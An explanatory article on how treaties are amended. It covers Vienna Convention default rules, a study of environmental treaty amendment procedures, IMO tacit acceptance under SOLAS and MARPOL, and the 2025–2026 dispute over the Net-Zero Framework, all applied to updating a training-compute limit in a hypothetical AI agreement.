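# Treaty provisions that speed up amendment and ratification, and their use in an AI agreement

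## How treaties are normally amended, and where the time goes

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The parties to a treaty in force are the states that have accepted it, and bodies such as the European Union where the treaty lets them join. An amendment is a formal change to the text, meant to apply to all the parties. According to InforMEA's *Environmental Governance*, a glossary page on a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, an amendment requires the same formalities as the original treaty. So governments have to negotiate again, and then each has to win approval at home again, often from a parliament.

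Parties amend some treaties often and others never. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) compared 371 environmental treaties to find out why. The parties to the 1979 convention on migratory species made their first formal change six years after concluding it, and later made ten more changes. The parties to the 1977 convention against hostile uses of environmental modification (turning weather or other natural processes into a weapon) have made none, although the techniques have advanced.

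An agreement on AI would probably need changes more often than either. For example, states might include a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model, that is, while adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to fit data. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of this kind appeals to treaty drafters because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, though it doesn't directly measure what the finished model can do.

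Suppose an AI agreement sets such a limit, and it becomes outdated because developers learn to build more capable models with the same number of operations. Models under the limit can then do what it was supposed to prevent. Most of the parties want a new limit in force within months. Which legal procedure could they use, how long would each step take, and which states would the new limit bind?

### The ordinary path

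A party to the treaty proposes an amendment, and the secretariat (the treaty's permanent office) or the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the treaty) sends it to all the other parties. Many treaties set a minimum time between sending the proposal and voting on it. The parties then meet and adopt the text, by vote or by consensus. Adoption settles the wording but does not make it binding. Each state must then obtain whatever approval its constitution requires and ratify the amendment by depositing a formal statement of acceptance with the depositary. Once enough states have ratified, there is usually a further waiting period before the amendment enters into force, or becomes legally binding. Officials still have to turn it into national rules that companies and laboratories must obey.

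The United Nations handbook on final clauses (2003), a guide for treaty drafters, includes a typical amendment clause from the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict. A party files its proposal with the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it and asks whether the parties want a conference. If at least a third of them want one within four months, the Secretary-General convenes it. A majority of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment, but the UN General Assembly must also approve it, and it enters into force once two thirds of the parties have accepted it. The four months are the only deadline. The clause sets no date for the conference and does not oblige any state to ratify by a particular day, or at all.

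Some amendments are adopted but never enter into force. Amendments to the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to take effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted them. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Governments put them all into a new convention in 1974. Part of the problem was that the number of acceptances needed rose as more states joined. A convention that needs 15 ratifications to enter into force needs 60 acceptances to amend once it has 90 parties. Even a government that has no objection to an amendment may take years to accept it. IMO's later conventions instead use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless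 enough states object.

### The default rules

Articles 39 to 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply where a treaty has no amendment clause, or an incomplete one. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement, and that agreement is legally a new treaty, made under the same rules as any other. Under Article 9, every state that takes part in drawing up the text must agree to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough. Under Article 24, the text enters into force when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it, unless they agree on some other rule.

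Article 40 protects existing parties by entitling each to notice of a proposed amendment and to a part in both deciding what to do about it and negotiating the result. Its fourth paragraph matters most for speed, because it provides that an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it. Under Article 30(4)(b), the old text still applies between that party and those that do join, since it is the only text both have accepted. Unless it declares a different intention, a state that later joins the treaty becomes a party to the amended version, but the old version governs its relations with parties that have not joined the amendment.

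The principle behind all this is that a treaty binds a state only with its consent. The practical reason is less obvious. The United Nations International Law Commission, the body of lawyers that drafted these articles, explained in its 1966 commentary that multilateral treaties had acquired so many parties that waiting for all of them had become "virtually impossible". States had already found a way round. The 1906 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers replaced the 1864 one only between the states that ratified it, and left the old one in force for everybody else. Leaving the reluctant under the old text was, in other words, itself a way of speeding things up, since it took from a single state the power to hold back the rest. (InforMEA defines the default as consent of all the parties, which is a little too strong for this reason.)

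The usual rule can leave two sets of obligations under one treaty, which the United Nations handbook lists as a drawback. For a training-compute limit, the effect would depend on whether the amendment lowers or raises the limit. Suppose three parties, A, B and C, share a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If an amendment lowers it to 10^25 and only A and B ratify, C can lawfully continue to train models with ten times as much compute as A and B may use, and A and B have to decide whether the new limit is worth keeping on those terms. If the amendment instead raises the limit to 10^27 and only A and B ratify, they release each other from the old limit but still owe it to C. Any training run above 10^26 would breach that obligation, so C can hold both of them to the old limit by not ratifying.

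Under Article 41, two or more parties may change the treaty between themselves alone if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor forbids it, they may still do so, provided the change doesn't affect the other parties' rights and duties or defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They must notify the other parties. A few states that host the largest AI developers could use this to adopt a stricter limit among themselves without waiting for anyone else, but not to relax a limit that they have an obligation to all the parties to keep.

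### The five parts of update time

Update time is the time from a formal proposal to the day the new obligation applies. Splitting it into five parts shows where each fast procedure saves time.

| Part | What happens | Length in an ordinary amendment | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The parties negotiate the new text | No limit | Putting the number or list in an annex, so that only one entry is open |
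| Notice before the vote | The parties study the proposal | The treaty often fixes a minimum | A shorter minimum |
| Period for ratifying or objecting | Each state accepts, objects or stays silent | No limit for ratifying | Tacit acceptance, or a vote that binds everyone |
| Lead-in | States prepare for the date of application | Often 30 days to 12 months | A shorter lead-in, or provisional application |
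| National implementation | Governments make or change their own rules | Varies by state | Powers that national law grants in advance |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an unusually exact amendment clause, which the United Nations handbook recommends for its clarity. After the Director-General circulates a proposal, a majority of the parties has 30 days to support further consideration. The amendment conference can meet no sooner than 60 days after circulation. A majority of all the parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. The amendment then binds every party 30 days after the last of the states that voted for it has ratified. Add up the fixed periods and the minimum is 90 days. Months would be enough, if ratification took no time. But every state that voted yes must ratify, and the slowest of them decides the date. (Nobody has tried any of this, since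 the treaty has never itself entered into force.)

Tacit acceptance shortens that third part by replacing the open-ended wait for ratification with a fixed period. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which change the controls on substances already on its lists, avoid the wait entirely because they bind every party without ratification. Changing a list or annex mainly saves drafting time, but it saves more if the treaty also sets an easier acceptance procedure for those changes. Under provisional application, states apply a text before it enters into force, so they need not wait for the required number of ratifications.

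None of these procedures does much to speed up national implementation. Treaties provide a lead-in partly so that states can legislate, and partly so that the depositary can warn them of the date. The lead-in and national implementation therefore overlap, and adding the lengths of all five parts would overstate the total. If a parliament is late, the treaty obligation still applies, because Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a state from using its own law to justify not complying. The state is then in breach, but that may not help the other parties if a company there is still lawfully training models above the new limit.

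Update time also excludes the time before anyone files a proposal. Laurens and colleagues argue that states change a treaty when they learn something about the problem or one another that they did not know while negotiating it. They found more frequent changes in treaties with strong institutions and with design features that anticipate revision. For a compute limit, this would mean that somebody has to notice that the limit no longer works and produce evidence the parties accept. If the parties took two years to agree on that, a fast amendment procedure would not shorten the delay.

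### What states have agreed to in practice

The broadest evidence on amendment clauses comes from environmental law. In *Treaty Amendment Procedures* (2023), Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and found amendment provisions in 335, just under half. Those 335 treaties contain 491 amendment procedures, because one treaty can have several, typically one for the main text and an easier one for annexes. Of the 491 procedures, 163 apply only to annexes, which hold details such as lists of species, substances and numerical limits.

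Treaties with such provisions averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for those without. This difference may be strong support for including a provision, but states presumably also write them into treaties they already expect to change.

Bélanger and Morin describe each amendment procedure by three components. Adoption is the rule for agreeing on the text. Entry into force is the number of acceptances the amendment needs to take effect, or the number of objections that will stop it. Coverage is which states the amendment binds once in force: only those that accept it, all those that do not object, all those that remain after the states that refuse it have left, or all parties. The components allow 124 combinations, of which 52 occur in real treaties, and they group these into four families by how much control a single state keeps. Two procedures were too unclear to place.

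Under the 166 procedures in the Hard Veto family, an amendment takes effect for any party only after all have consented. For example, an amendment to the Arctic agreement on marine oil pollution enters into force 120 days after the depositary receives the last party's notice that it has finished its internal procedures.

Under the 100 Soft Veto procedures, any party can block the adoption of an amendment, but once adopted, the amendment can enter into force before every party has ratified it. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources, for example, the parties present must adopt an amendment by consensus. It enters into force once two thirds of all parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified. A state can support adoption to avoid a dispute and then never ratify, which is a weakness if the parties need to know quickly who will be bound.

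Soft Majority is the largest family, with 193. A qualified majority can adopt an amendment over a minority's opposition, but a state in the minority can still decline to be bound by it. For example, parties to the UN climate convention can adopt an amendment by a three-fourths vote if consensus fails. The amendment takes effect only after three fourths of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. This family includes more than half of the annex-only procedures. Its treaties are also the most heavily amended, averaging 2.75 amendments each, compared with 0.87 for Hard Veto and 0.62 for Soft Veto.

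Opting out of amendments can leave a treaty's parties badly split between the old and new texts. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants began with 12 substances. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, 20 more had been added, of which Australia had accepted none, India had accepted eight and China had accepted eleven. They suggest measuring the split by counting pairs of states. Six parties make 15 pairs. If one party stays out of an amendment, 5 pairs remain under the old text, and if two stay out, 9 do, which is a majority.

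Only 30 procedures are Hard Majority, where a state can neither block a change nor stay in the treaty under the old rules. The International Tropical Timber Agreement has one of the more elaborate ones. Its producing and consuming members vote as separate blocs, and both blocs must approve an amendment and then accept it by large majorities. The remaining members then have 90 days to accept. After that, the amendment enters into force and any member that still has not accepted it ceases to be a party. Treaties with Hard Majority procedures averaged 1.40 amendments, about the same as all treaties with an amendment procedure, though the sample is small.

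The four families sort procedures by who can block a change, but they are a poor guide to how long a change takes. Bélanger and Morin reduced the number of families to four by merging rules that require explicit acceptance with rules that treat silence as acceptance. A Soft Majority amendment may therefore take effect on a date known in advance, or wait indefinitely for ratifications.

Hard Veto and Soft Veto together make up 54.2 percent of all procedures, so most procedures let any one party block adoption or entry into force. The median signing year is 1993 or 1994 for every family, which shows no drift towards looser rules. Veto procedures cluster in small treaties, with a median of 8 parties for Hard Veto and 38 for Soft Majority. A small AI agreement among major powers would resemble the Hard Veto group. Treaties that include the United States or Russia also lean towards Hard Veto.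 Treaties that include China lean towards Soft Majority, but that may only reflect China's preference for large treaties, and it is weak evidence of what China would accept in a small one.

Just 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state to a change it never accepted unless it quit the treaty. Most of these are limited in some way. A two-thirds majority can bind every party to an amendment of the International Plant Protection Convention only if the amendment creates no new obligations. Amendments to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty can bind a dissenting party, but not one of the Original Parties, the nuclear powers that negotiated the treaty, because each of them holds a veto. States with large AI developers would very likely ask for the same veto in an AI agreement. A few of the 16 procedures do cover substantive changes, including those in the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty,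 the convention on the International Hydrographic Organization, and the Abidjan Convention on the West African coast, whose procedure does not even require ratification. Bélanger and Morin found no amendment to any of these three treaties that had taken effect.

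## Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

IMO adopted tacit acceptance after years of trying the ordinary method. Its 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) entered into force in 1965, but six sets of amendments, from 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, never took effect. The 1974 convention absorbed them, but it needed its own ratifications and entered into force only in May 1980. A safety rule that governments agreed on in 1966 therefore took about fourteen years to become binding.

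SOLAS 1974 has a short set of articles, on matters such as joining and amending the treaty, and a long annex of technical chapters on subjects such as construction, fire protection, lifeboats and radio. Almost every rule that a shipbuilder or captain would recognise is in the annex. The treaty keeps explicit acceptance for amendments to the articles and to chapter I of the annex, which covers general provisions on surveys and certificates, and uses tacit acceptance for amendments to the rest. IMO's 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, makes a similar division.

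### How an amendment passes under SOLAS

The amendment rules are in Article VIII, which South Africa reprints in a schedule to its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*. A government sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it to all IMO members and all parties at least six months before IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Parties that do not belong to IMO may also take part in the committee's deliberations. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment, if at least a third of all parties are present. The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to every party, and the period for objecting begins.

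After that, supporters of the amendment do not need to do anything. It counts as accepted after two years, unless the committee set a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds vote when adopting it. The amendment fails if, during that period, more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' enclosed volume. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the period ends for every party that has not objected.

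Suppose there are 150 parties. Fifty are enough for a vote, and if all fifty vote, 34 of them can adopt an amendment. To stop it, 51 parties must then object in writing. Under the 1960 convention, the supporters would have needed 100 written acceptances. In practice, the committee normally works by consensus, so amendments usually have wider support than in this example. The tonnage rule protects states with large ship registers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where owners from all over the world register their ships, together hold more than two fifths of world tonnage and would need only one or two other large registers to block an amendment.

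A government can also opt out of an amendment without blocking it for others. If a government objects, the amendment does not bind it until it withdraws the objection. If it only needs more time, it can exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment enters into force, or longer if the committee allowed that when it adopted the amendment.

Objecting to an amendment disadvantages a state's ships more than taking the temporary exemption does. A ship carries safety certificates from its flag state, the state that registers it, and other parties honour them. If the flag state objects, parties that accepted the amendment no longer have to honour its certificates on the matters the amendment covers. They must still honour the certificates of a state that took only the temporary exemption. According to IMO, port inspectors with clear grounds to doubt a ship's certificates must keep it from sailing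 until it can do so without danger to the people on board. A state whose ships trade worldwide therefore gains less from objecting than the text of Article VIII suggests.

An amendment to the articles or to chapter I needs express acceptance by two thirds of all parties. It enters into force six months after that threshold is met, and only for the parties that accepted it.

### What MARPOL does differently

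MARPOL's annexes cover oil, chemicals, packaged goods, sewage, garbage and air pollution, and the Marine Environment Protection Committee handles amendments to them. Article 16, which South Africa reprints in its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, also requires that an amendment be circulated for six months and win a two-thirds vote, but it sets no quorum. The period for objecting can be as short as ten months. Objections from one third of the parties are enough to block an amendment, while SOLAS requires more than a third. The tonnage rule is the same in both treaties.

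The committee can also require explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex. Two thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, must then accept the amendment. A party also has an option that SOLAS lacks. It can declare, at any time before an amendment enters into force, that the amendment will not bind it without its express approval. The United States did this with the double-hull rules for oil tankers, which governments adopted in March 1992, because it already had its own double-hull law with a different timetable. The rules entered into force for most other parties in July 1993.

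MARPOL requires explicit acceptance for amendments to its articles and its protocol on arbitration, and for any new annex. The parties therefore cannot extend the treaty to a new subject by tacit acceptance. Governments adopted the air-pollution annex in 1997 through a separate protocol that states had to ratify, and it entered into force in May 2005. They have since tightened it repeatedly by tacit acceptance, in well under two years when they wanted to. Under an AI agreement built like MARPOL, the parties could quickly change a training-compute limit that was already in an annex, but adding a first set of rules on autonomous weapons, for example, would require explicit acceptance.

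### The shortest lawful time

Under SOLAS, an amendment takes at least 18 months from adoption to enter into force, with a year for objections followed by a six-month lead-in. Under MARPOL, the minimum is 16 months. Amendments also circulate for six months before adoption, so the whole process takes at least 24 months under SOLAS and 22 under MARPOL.

Both treaties also allow amendment by a special conference, which IMO must convene if a third of the parties support a request for one. The usual periods apply to amendments adopted by a conference "unless the Conference decides otherwise", and neither treaty sets a minimum length for these periods. In May 1994 a SOLAS conference agreed on an accelerated procedure for exceptional circumstances, under which a later conference can cut the period for objecting from a year to six months. It did not change the circulation and lead-in periods.

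| Minimum period, in months | SOLAS | MARPOL | SOLAS, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation before the vote | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Period for objecting | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Lead-in | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total from adoption | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Total from proposal | 24 | 22 | 18 |

There is no well-known case of governments using the accelerated procedure. They had an obvious opportunity with the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which they negotiated after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The code requires ships and ports to have security assessments, approved plans and trained security officers. A SOLAS conference adopted it on 12 December 2002, together with the amendments that made it mandatory. Governments were in a hurry, and the accelerated procedure requires only a conference, which they already had in session. They still set the date of acceptance more than a year later,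 at 1 January 2004, and the code entered into force on 1 July 2004.

That is eighteen and a half months after adoption, less than three weeks above the ordinary minimum. The accelerated procedure could have saved about another six months. The conference probably chose not to go faster because tens of thousands of ships and thousands of port facilities had to comply, and fewer would have been ready by an earlier date. If so, national implementation limited the speed, not the treaty. The whole process took almost 34 months from the attacks, including about fifteen months of negotiation.

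### What real amendments took

According to IMO, amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, but the range for recent amendments is wider. Most of the dates below come from IMO's list of past and upcoming changes and its announcement of the amendments in force from 1 January 2026. The older SOLAS dates come from treaty texts published by the UK government (2020).

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Months |
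|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL: reporting of fuel consumption | October 2016 | March 2018 | 16 |
| MARPOL: stricter sulphur limit in the Mediterranean | December 2022 | May 2024 | 16 |
| SOLAS: security code | December 2002 | July 2004 | 18 |
| SOLAS: life-saving appliances | May 2014 | January 2016 | 19 |
| SOLAS: reporting of lost containers | May 2024 | January 2026 | 19 |
| SOLAS: ships carrying offshore workers | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 |
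| SOLAS: lifting appliances | June 2023 | January 2026 | 31 |
| SOLAS: flashpoint of oil fuel | November 2022 | January 2026 | 38 |
| SOLAS: amendments of 19 May 2016 | May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 |
| SOLAS: inert gas systems | June 2019 | January 2024 | 55 |

The MARPOL amendments took almost exactly the minimum time the treaty allows. For the fuel-consumption rules, IMO's committee set the acceptance date at 1 September 2017, ten months and a few days after adoption. The timing of SOLAS amendments varies much more, and legal requirements do not account for the variation. In November 2022, the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the chapter on ships carrying offshore workers and the flashpoint rule at the same meeting, but set the flashpoint rule to enter into force eighteen months later than the chapter.

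The lost-containers rule is a fair example of a routine change. It requires the master of a ship that loses containers overboard to report their position and number to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, which then reports to IMO. Governments had to amend both MARPOL and SOLAS to introduce the rule. They adopted the MARPOL amendments in March 2024 and the SOLAS amendments in May, and both entered into force on the same day.

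An amendment can also enter into force before its requirements apply. The Mediterranean rule is the closest of these to a compute limit because it lowered a single number, the maximum sulphur content of ships' fuel, from 0.50 percent to 0.10 percent by mass. It entered into force on 1 May 2024, but ships had to meet the new limit only from 1 May 2025, more than 28 months after adoption. New ventilation requirements for enclosed lifeboats entered into force in January 2026 but apply only to lifeboats installed from 2029. Under both treaties, a change to the structure of ships normally applies only to new ships. Ships are expensive to alter and last for decades, but a developer could comply with a lower compute limit by not starting a training run, so an AI agreement would have less need for such delays.

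### The four-year cycle

The range for SOLAS is wide mainly because the Maritime Safety Committee agreed in 1991 that amendments should enter into force together, once every four years. The committee later let the practice lapse, then revived it in May 2014 through IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). The first common date was 1 January 2020 and the second was 1 January 2024. An amendment adopted less than 18 months before a common date enters into force on the next one.

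An amendment therefore takes effect between 18 and 66 months after adoption, depending on how soon the next cut-off falls. If adoptions were spread evenly over the cycle, the average wait would be 42 months. The inert gas rules in the table were adopted less than a year after the July 2018 cut-off for the 2020 date, so they did not take effect until 2024.

The usual explanation for the cycle is that tacit acceptance produced amendments so often that national administrations, shipyards and equipment makers struggled to keep up. Ships built a few months apart could also fall under different rules. A common date lets administrations and industry prepare for several changes at once. The cycle is not in Article VIII, which still permits amendments to take effect after 18 months. Governments chose to move more slowly than the treaty allows, and parties to an AI agreement might come under the same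 pressure from companies that want stable rules.

The committee allowed itself to act outside the cycle after a serious accident or near miss, if similar incidents are likely to affect a significant part of the world fleet and the existing rules are inadequate or missing. It can also do so when changes in other regulatory regimes cannot wait. Codes that already have their own schedule, such as the one on dangerous goods, keep that schedule.

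The cycle is now followed fairly loosely. SOLAS amendments entered into force in July 2024 and January 2026, neither of which is one of the cycle's common dates. The January 2026 amendments include a measure that does not seem to address an emergency, a requirement for new container ships and bulk carriers to carry an electronic inclinometer, which records how far the ship rolls.

States can also apply a rule before it enters into force. In November 2020 the committee adopted a change to the rules on watertight bulkheads, due to enter into force in January 2024. IMO's *Voluntary early implementation of the amendments to SOLAS regulation II-1/12* (2020), a circular from that December, invited parties to apply the change at once. A party could therefore apply it about three years early, but could not require others to do the same.

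### Why silence works better than signature

Much of the advantage of tacit acceptance comes from counting governments that do not reply as accepting. Suppose that, of the same 150 parties, 50 write to support an amendment by the deadline, 10 write to oppose it and 90 do not reply. Under explicit acceptance, the amendment has only 50 of the 100 acceptances it needs, and it binds nobody. Under tacit acceptance, the 10 objections fall short of the 51 needed to block it, and it binds the other 140 parties.

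Most of the 90 probably have no view. Formally accepting an amendment takes officials' time, and perhaps a parliament's, and a government loses very little by putting it off. Objecting takes effort too, and the Secretary-General tells all the parties about it, so the government has to defend its refusal of a safety or pollution rule that most of the others support. Its shipowners may also have trouble with their certificates.

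Tacit acceptance also lets industry plan. Once a rule is adopted, a shipyard knows when it will apply unless an unusual number of governments object, so it can redesign ships and order equipment. Companies that have spent money preparing for a rule then have a reason to want it to take effect on time. Under explicit acceptance, the date depends on when the last necessary government ratifies, and companies that prepare early may be preparing for a rule that never takes effect.

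Psychology may add to these practical reasons. In *Treaty Options* (2013), Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, examined how states respond to clauses that let them choose how far to commit themselves. Some treaties let states opt in to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, while others include that jurisdiction by default and let states opt out. A state that cares about the court should make the same choice either way. But 80 percent of states kept the court's jurisdiction when they would have had to opt out, and only a small percentage accepted it when they had to opt in, according to Joy Hyvarinen's summary of the results in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. Hyvarinen notes that under the UN climate convention, an opt-in treaty, only the Netherlands had accepted the court's jurisdiction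 by 2013.

This tendency is often called status quo bias. According to Hyvarinen, Galbraith draws on studies showing that people tend to favour whichever option is presented as the status quo or default. But inertia can't be the whole explanation. Galbraith found that states join optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they accept opt-in clauses in the main treaty, even though a protocol takes more work because it is a separate treaty that a state has to sign and ratify. Whether drafters offer a choice as a clause or as a separate protocol therefore seems to have an effect of its own.

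The gap between these figures is large, and its direction matches IMO's experience, but the figures may not fully apply to amendments. States may write opt-out clauses into treaties where they already expect little trouble from the court, which would raise the 80 percent. Accepting a court's jurisdiction also places no burden on a state until somebody sues, whereas a new rule on ships costs money on a known date. Galbraith's evidence therefore supports treating silence as acceptance, but it doesn't show that governments would stay silent about a change that hurt them badly.

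They might also anticipate the effect. Tomer Broude, on the law blog Opinio Juris (2015), asks whether negotiators recognise the biases that their treaty clauses will exploit. A government that recognises these biases and expects to dislike later amendments has good reason to insist on explicit acceptance while the treaty is still a draft.

Galbraith (2015), in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*, provides separate evidence on the effect of fixed dates from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997. Most signatories had signed in 1993. Only eleven signed afterwards, four of them in April 1997. The Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, also warned the United States Senate of what the country would lose by ratifying late. Galbraith considers several of these warnings exaggerated, since some of the losses would have followed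 from staying outside the convention and not from missing the date, but the deadline still pushed the Senate to act. Galbraith claims only that many findings from laboratory research on deadlines have at least modest relevance to diplomacy.

### How often governments object

Objections are rare, and there is no well-known case of an amendment to SOLAS or MARPOL failing because enough parties objected after adoption. The IEA Database, a University of Oregon collection of environmental agreements, has typical entries for three MARPOL amendments. It records no objections to *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* by the deadline of 1 April 2014, so the changes entered into force that October. It also records none to *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, in force from August 2005, or *Amendments To Annex I*, in force from April 1993. These are only three of many amendments, and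 all were fairly technical.

Few governments object, partly because the committee has usually dealt with the complaints that mattered by the time the period for objecting starts. Before then, a government that dislikes a proposal can weaken it in committee, ask for a later date or try to prevent the two-thirds majority. Governments that want to stop a controversial change have good reason to fight it before adoption, as they did over shipping emissions in 2025.

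Two features of shipping also make tacit acceptance easier than it might be for AI. First, ships call at foreign ports, where inspectors can apply a new rule to them even if their flag state objects. A company can train a model without leaving its own country, so a state could object to a compute limit with little consequence unless the agreement penalized objections, for example by restricting access to advanced chips. Second, no single state registers half of the world's shipping tonnage, but the United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. If the drafters copied the IMO's tonnage rule but counted computing capacity instead, the United States could probably block any amendment alone.

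## The IMO Net-Zero Framework, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 governments stopped a large amendment to MARPOL before IMO's environment committee could adopt it. The drafters had planned to bring it into force by tacit acceptance, which had worked for routine changes for decades, but several powerful states opposed the substance of this one.

The amendment, called the Net-Zero Framework, would add a chapter to Annex VI, MARPOL's annex on air pollution, with a fuel standard and a charge. It covers ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide (IMO, 2025). The approved text sets two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship releases per unit of energy it uses, counted from the extraction of the fuel to its use on board, and both would tighten every year. A ship over the limits would have to cover the excess with surplus units from cleaner ships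 or by paying into a new IMO fund. For ships that miss even the looser limit, Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) gives the price as $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The fund would reward ships that use very clean fuels and help developing countries with the transition.

Because Annex VI already exists, a new chapter in it, unlike a new annex, can enter into force by tacit acceptance.

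### The first vote and the plan

The committee approved the draft at its session of 7 to 11 April 2025. Approval only sends a text out for adoption at a later meeting. The vote was 63 to 16 with 24 abstentions, according to *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course for net zero*, published by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers. The United States did not attend.

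Adoption would need two thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting, not counting abstentions. On the April figures, 63 in favor and 16 against, the framework would have passed easily. If the 24 abstainers had all voted against, however, support would have fallen to 61 percent, below the two-thirds threshold. IMarEST puts the number of votes needed at 73, about two thirds of all 108 parties, but that would apply only if every party voted yes or no.

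Governments planned to adopt the text in October 2025, just after the six months of circulation that MARPOL requires. Tacit acceptance would take another 16 months, and Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from MEPC 83* gives the intended date of entry into force as 1 March 2027. The drafters relied on this timetable and wrote fixed dates into the text, including 1 January 2028 for the start of monitoring.

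### The attempt to require explicit acceptance

The committee met in extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had threatened tariffs and port charges in the weeks before. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that President Trump attacked the framework online the day before the expected vote as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

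On the second day of the session, the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance for this amendment, and Saudi Arabia backed the request. MARPOL already allows the committee to make that choice when it adopts an amendment to an annex, although *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, a report in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, treats the request as a change to the rules. But the committee had always used tacit acceptance, and supporters of the framework complained that nobody had questioned this practice until that Wednesday.

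Under tacit acceptance, the framework would have entered into force unless 36 of the 108 parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, objected within ten months. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, to notify IMO that they accepted, so 37 parties could have kept it from entering into force by doing nothing.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, with their large ship registers, could have come close to doing the same on their own. In *Ambition won't be enough* (2026), published by the marine-fuel news service ENGINE, Sapphire Ross of the climate group Opportunity Green suggests that explicit acceptance may reduce the risk of a single blocking coalition. This seems doubtful, because the same registers could withhold their acceptances. Under tacit acceptance, they would at least have to object openly.

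The US delegation called explicit acceptance a "simple way to forestall those concerns" about cost and division, and said it would not affect IMO's work timetable. Shipping bodies expected it to greatly affect the date of entry into force. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned of uncertainty that "might be measured in years or decades". The shipowners' association BIMCO wrote in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that, under explicit acceptance, some of the fixed dates in the text could pass before the framework entered into force. It was unclear when the requirements tied to those dates would then apply, and BIMCO could not rule out that some would be retroactive.

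Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India called the existing procedure crucial. China had backed the framework the day before but, as Lloyd's List reports, now seemed to favour explicit acceptance. The committee's chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found a majority for tacit acceptance and passed the question to a drafting group. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports in its *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) that the group left both versions in the text.

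### The vote to adjourn

The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure. On the Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The Maritime Executive attributes the idea to IMO's secretariat, which could also be true.

Those figures add up to 127 states, but only the 108 parties to Annex VI could have voted on adopting the framework. At least 19 of the states counted in the adjournment vote therefore had no vote on adoption, and the totals don't show how those states voted on adjournment.

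Many states had also changed position since April. ENGINE counts 15 that had voted for the draft and now voted for delay, including China, India, Panama and the Bahamas, and 10 more that had supported it and now abstained, including Greece, Japan and South Korea. Even if all 15 had supported the draft again in a vote on adoption, and everyone else had voted as they did on the adjournment, the result would have been 64 to 42, or 60 percent in favour. This estimate is rough because some of the 42 may not have been parties, but it suggests that adoption would probably have failed, and some supporters may have preferred a delay to a defeat.

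### From the approved text to a new outline

The opponents kept resisting the framework during the year instead of trying to repair the text. Before the committee's next regular session, the United States asked IMO to end work on the framework and not to reconvene the adjourned meeting, according to Ships & Ports' *US Pushes IMO to Scrap Net Zero Plan as Global Divisions Deepen* (2026). Algeria and seven other states, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, argued that the framework lacked the consensus needed to implement it. The United States and several oil producers were still pressing for explicit acceptance, while seven Pacific island states asked for the text to be adopted as approved.

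The committee met from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and took neither course. It set up a working group to look for agreement and let members propose new changes to the approved draft. It also set aside 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned session, if the committee confirmed this in the same week. Researchers at University College London (UCL) counted 59 states in favour of using the approved framework as the basis for the group's work, ENGINE reports. They took this as a sign of growing support, but the states were taking positions on the group's terms of reference, not voting on adoption.

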